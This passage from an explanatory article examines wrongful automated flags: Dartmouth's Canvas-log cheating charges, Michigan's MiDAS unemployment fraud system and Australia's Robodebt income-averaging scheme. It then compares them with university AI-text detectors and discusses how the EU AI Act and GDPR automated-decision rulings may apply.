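5. Does anyone count the wrong flags? Australian Catholic University would not say how many students it had wrongly accused.

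The three cases that follow did not involve AI detectors, and two of them had nothing to do with education.

### Dartmouth's medical school

In January 2021, Dartmouth College's medical school began investigating whether some students had opened course materials during closed-book online exams, according to New Hampshire Public Radio. The evidence came from Canvas, the course website, which logs the pages each account loads. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the school had tracked this activity without students' knowledge. In March the school charged 17 students with cheating, the New York Times reported in *Dartmouth medical school drops online cheating cases against students* (2021).

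When a student's account loaded a page during an exam, the school inferred that the student was reading it. But a phone or laptop left logged in can load pages while its owner is doing something else. The school dismissed seven of the 17 cases, and in one of them administrators conceded that "automated Canvas processes are likely to have created the data". The dismissals gave the school reason to doubt the other ten cases, which relied on the same kind of log.

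A committee recommended expelling three of the ten students and giving the other seven lesser penalties, according to the Press Herald. The Dartmouth, the student newspaper, reported that the school suspended at least three students and that others faced failing a course, having unprofessional conduct noted on their transcripts or repeating a year.

Accused students said they had less than 48 hours to respond and received incomplete logs. Some had two minutes to make their case in an online hearing, according to a New York Times report quoted by On EdTech, an education technology newsletter. Some also said the school advised them to confess. The dean, Duane Compton, denied this and called the school's methods fair and valid.

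According to EFF, an American digital rights group, many of the missing log entries were for pages unrelated to the exam. A student who was cheating would have had little reason to open those pages, so the entries suggested automatic activity. A student would have needed the complete log, rather than a few selected lines, to show this.

Canvas's documentation said that nobody should use the logs "in isolation" for high-stakes analysis of single users. EFF and FIRE, a group that defends students' rights, warned the school in March that its evidence was too weak. The school could also have tested its inference by leaving a few devices logged in to a course page overnight and reading the log the next morning.

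In June, Compton dismissed the remaining charges, citing "new information received from our learning management system provider", according to KION's *Dartmouth medical school drops cheating sanctions against students*. He apologised and said the students' transcripts would not mention the proceedings. The logs could not show which of the 17 students, if any, had looked at their notes, so the dismissal does not prove that none did, and nobody will know how many of the flags were wrong.

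### Michigan's unemployment system

Dartmouth at least had a committee, but Michigan's computer system for unemployment insurance, MiDAS, was designed to find fraud without human oversight, according to the news site Bridge Michigan. It flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state later reviewed some of those cases and found that the system had been wrong in 93% of them, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

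A finding of fraud requires inferring that a claimant received money they were not entitled to and that they got it by deliberate deceit. Records can support the first inference, but an overpayment can also result from a mistake by the employer or the agency, or from a claimant's honest confusion about a form. Similarly, matching text does not by itself establish plagiarism. A lecturer who reads a similarity report can at least notice that a matching passage is in quotation marks, but MiDAS made fraud findings without human review.

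The system also decided the cases it flagged, so claimants who disagreed had to get a decision overturned rather than just respond to a suspicion. Many people with valid claims had to pay money back. They were out of work when they claimed, which made it harder to repay the money and to find a lawyer.

If the 93% error rate in the reviewed cases held for all 53,633 flags, about 49,900 of them were wrong. Bridge Michigan reports that the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims, which would be about three-quarters of the flags. The reviewed cases may not have been typical, and the two counts may use different definitions, but by either figure most of the flags were wrong.

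The 93% is the share of flags that were wrong, not the false positive rate. If Michigan had handled a million honest claims in that period, a number invented for this example, 49,900 wrong flags would be a false positive rate of about 5%. An official who heard only that the software cleared 95% of honest claims might have been satisfied with it.

Removing the reviewers also removed the easiest way to notice the problem. When staff check each flag, the cases they reject give a running count of errors. Without those checks, the agency learns of errors only from people who appeal, and its records don't distinguish people who paid because they did not understand the letter from people who were guilty. The state's review came more than a year after the period it examined. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, then demanded a review of every case the system had decided by itself. The state agreed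 to reforms in 2017 and later chose a contractor to replace MiDAS for $78 million.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, checked the income that people on benefits had reported. They reported it every fortnight, and the size of each payment depended on it. The tax office's records covered longer periods, so the scheme divided those earnings evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

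Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000, then loses the job. For the other 13 fortnights they claim benefits and correctly report no income. Averaging A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 each, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The tax record and the person's reports are both correct, and the error comes from the averaging.

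Averaging income works for people with steady pay, but many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2021), Justice Murphy wrote that this should have been obvious to the officials in charge. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, had warned about averaging in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Checking the method against a few hundred people's payslips would have exposed the fault before any letters went out.

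The scheme then required recipients to explain the discrepancy. Anyone who did not supply enough information owed the debt, and the government could take it from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. The debts went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, so people needed payslips from jobs they had left years before, which many no longer had. The letters did not say how the debt had arisen, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, so recipients did not have the evidence against them.

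According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people did owe money, and when officials later recalculated the debts by a proper method, they sometimes arrived at a sum at least as large as the amount already recovered. But the government had demanded the money without evidence that these people owed it, much as a university can rely on evidence that doesn't show cheating to punish a student who did cheat.

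In 2021 the court declared such a debt decision invalid if the government had assumed that a person earned more than they reported, relied only on averaged tax data, and had no other evidence that the person earned at a constant rate. Many universities have written what is in practice the same rule for AI scores, that a flag cannot be the only evidence. The Australian declaration came after the scheme had ended.

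The government had plenty of earlier warnings. Lawyers in its social services department advised in late 2014 that averaging might not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry. The budget package that contained the scheme was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Once the scheme was running, a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for debts. These rulings were evidence that the scheme was wrongly flagging people, but those who could have stopped it ignored them.

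The inquiry's report said that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. That is probably right, but human review alone would not have been enough. An official who saw only the tax total and the averaged figure in each file would have approved the same debts. Officials also needed payslips or employers' records, and the authority to drop a case without them. The inquiry recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions across government.

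The full history took years to emerge. A class action began in November 2019, the month the scheme stopped, and during the case the government admitted that the debts had no proper legal basis. The case settled for about A$112 million in 2021. At the time, Justice Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The inquiry later published thousands of documents that the claimants had not seen. These supported allegations that some officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was.

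In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million. The estimated date for the last individual claims is July 2028. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. Justice Beach wrote that there were many documented deaths connected to the debts.

### Where the comparison with student discipline fails

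The most important difference is that the state has more power over people than a university does. A university can fail or expel students, and three medical students at Dartmouth faced losing their careers, but a university cannot take money out of students' bank accounts. People who depend on benefits also cannot easily choose another government. Justice Murphy based his criticism partly on that imbalance and on the principle that a state must have a legal basis before it demands money from its citizens. Courts usually defer to universities on discipline, so a student accused of using AI could not rely on the Robodebt rulings in the same way.

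Students are also in a worse position because a flag against them can be harder to check. Payslips, bank statements or an employer can usually establish a person's income in a given fortnight, even years later. Michigan and Australia could have checked their flags but chose not to pay for the checks. A university may investigate as thoroughly as it can and still find no record of who wrote an essay.

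The harm from missing a real offender also differs. If a benefits agency overlooks an overpayment, taxpayers lose a sum that the government can estimate and, if it is small, write off. If a medical school overlooks cheating, it may graduate a doctor who does not know the material. That could justify investigating weaker suspicions, but not punishing students on weaker evidence, since expelling the wrong student does not protect patients.

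A mistake also does more harm when it is applied to more people. A lecturer who misreads AI reports harms the students in one course, and colleagues may handle the same kind of report better. Robodebt applied one mistake to everyone it checked. A university comes closer to doing the same when it sets a single AI threshold and refers every student who scores above it.

### Whether the EU's AI Act covers detectors

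*The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education* (Limante, 2026) sets out the duties that the European Union's AI Act places on suppliers and users of educational systems it classes as high-risk. Suppliers must manage risks, meet requirements on data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, and show that they comply before they sell the system. Institutions that use it must train their staff, oversee it and keep its logs. Some must also inform the people affected or assess the effect on their fundamental rights.

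The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems meant to monitor and detect prohibited behaviour by students during tests. The EU postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. One reason was that the bodies writing the technical standards had missed two deadlines. A supplier that follows those standards can presume its system complies. By October 2026, only one of them, on quality management, had appeared.

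Detectors used on ordinary coursework are probably not covered by the high-risk entry. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit the entry to controlled tests, such as supervised written or oral exams. They exclude software that checks homework and essays for plagiarism, because students do that work unsupervised and the software examines it only after they hand it in. The draft does not mention AI detectors, but both reasons apply to a detector that scores a submitted essay.

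It is less clear whether detectors used on exam answers qualify. The draft counts plagiarism as prohibited behaviour and says that monitoring can take place after the event, but it also says that the supplier must intend the system for use during a controlled test. A detector might therefore qualify if it were sold specifically for checking typed exam answers, but would not if it were sold for essays. The Act probably would not have covered the Dartmouth logs, since a list of page requests is not AI and the supplier had warned against using it this way.

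Another entry covers AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes, including software that proposes grades. A detector estimates who wrote the text, not how well the student has learned, so it probably falls outside this entry too. However, the Commission would treat linked components as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person. A product that proposed a grade and lowered it when the AI score was high could therefore count as high-risk as a whole.

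A supplier cannot avoid the high-risk label merely by requiring a person to review the output. The Act does exempt some listed systems that play a minor part, but one example in the Commission's draft is hard to reconcile with the universities' experience. In the example, an exam supervisor suspects a student of cheating and uses AI to confirm or reject the suspicion. The draft exempts the system because it treats this as improving work that a person has already completed. The professor at the University of California, Davis, used GPTZero in the same way on William Quarterman's exam. Software that seems to confirm a suspicion can lead to an accusation, so its accuracy matters at least as much as that of software that raises the suspicion.

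These guidelines may change. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When a score is itself a decision

Data protection law may cover coursework detectors that the AI Act does not. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where a contract or consent is the basis, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

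Most universities would answer that a person makes the decision and the software only supplies a number. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made the same argument about loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court called OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked what data SCHUFA held, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the decisions.

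The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. In CJEU (2023), it reasoned that calculating a probability can count as a decision, and that SCHUFA did this automatically. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. When a lender draws strongly on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, SCHUFA would owe people no explanation, and the bank would be unable to give one.

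An accused student can face the same gap, because the lecturer cannot explain the AI score and the supplier does not decide the case. The ruling concerned credit, so it could apply to a detector only by analogy. The analogy is strongest where a high score almost always leads to a penalty. If a panel found against 95 of every 100 students above a threshold and gave no reasons beyond the score, a court could well conclude that the score had decided the cases. That conclusion would be much harder to reach about Washington State University, whose hearing boards cleared students when the detector result was the only evidence.

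A university's written policy would therefore matter less than how it had handled flags in practice. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, points out that the judges relied on the German court's description of what banks did. A university's best evidence would be a record of how many flags it had dropped and why. Without one, it would struggle to prove that its staff had done more than approve the software's result.

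A further ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check, according to Recent Developments in European Consumer Law's *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The court held that people in her position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed weakening Article 22. A later draft compromise between member states dropped that change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, but the draft was not the final text.

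If a court extended these rulings to AI detectors, a university that relied strongly on a score would have to explain how the software reached it. Turnitin says this is not always possible with its own detector.
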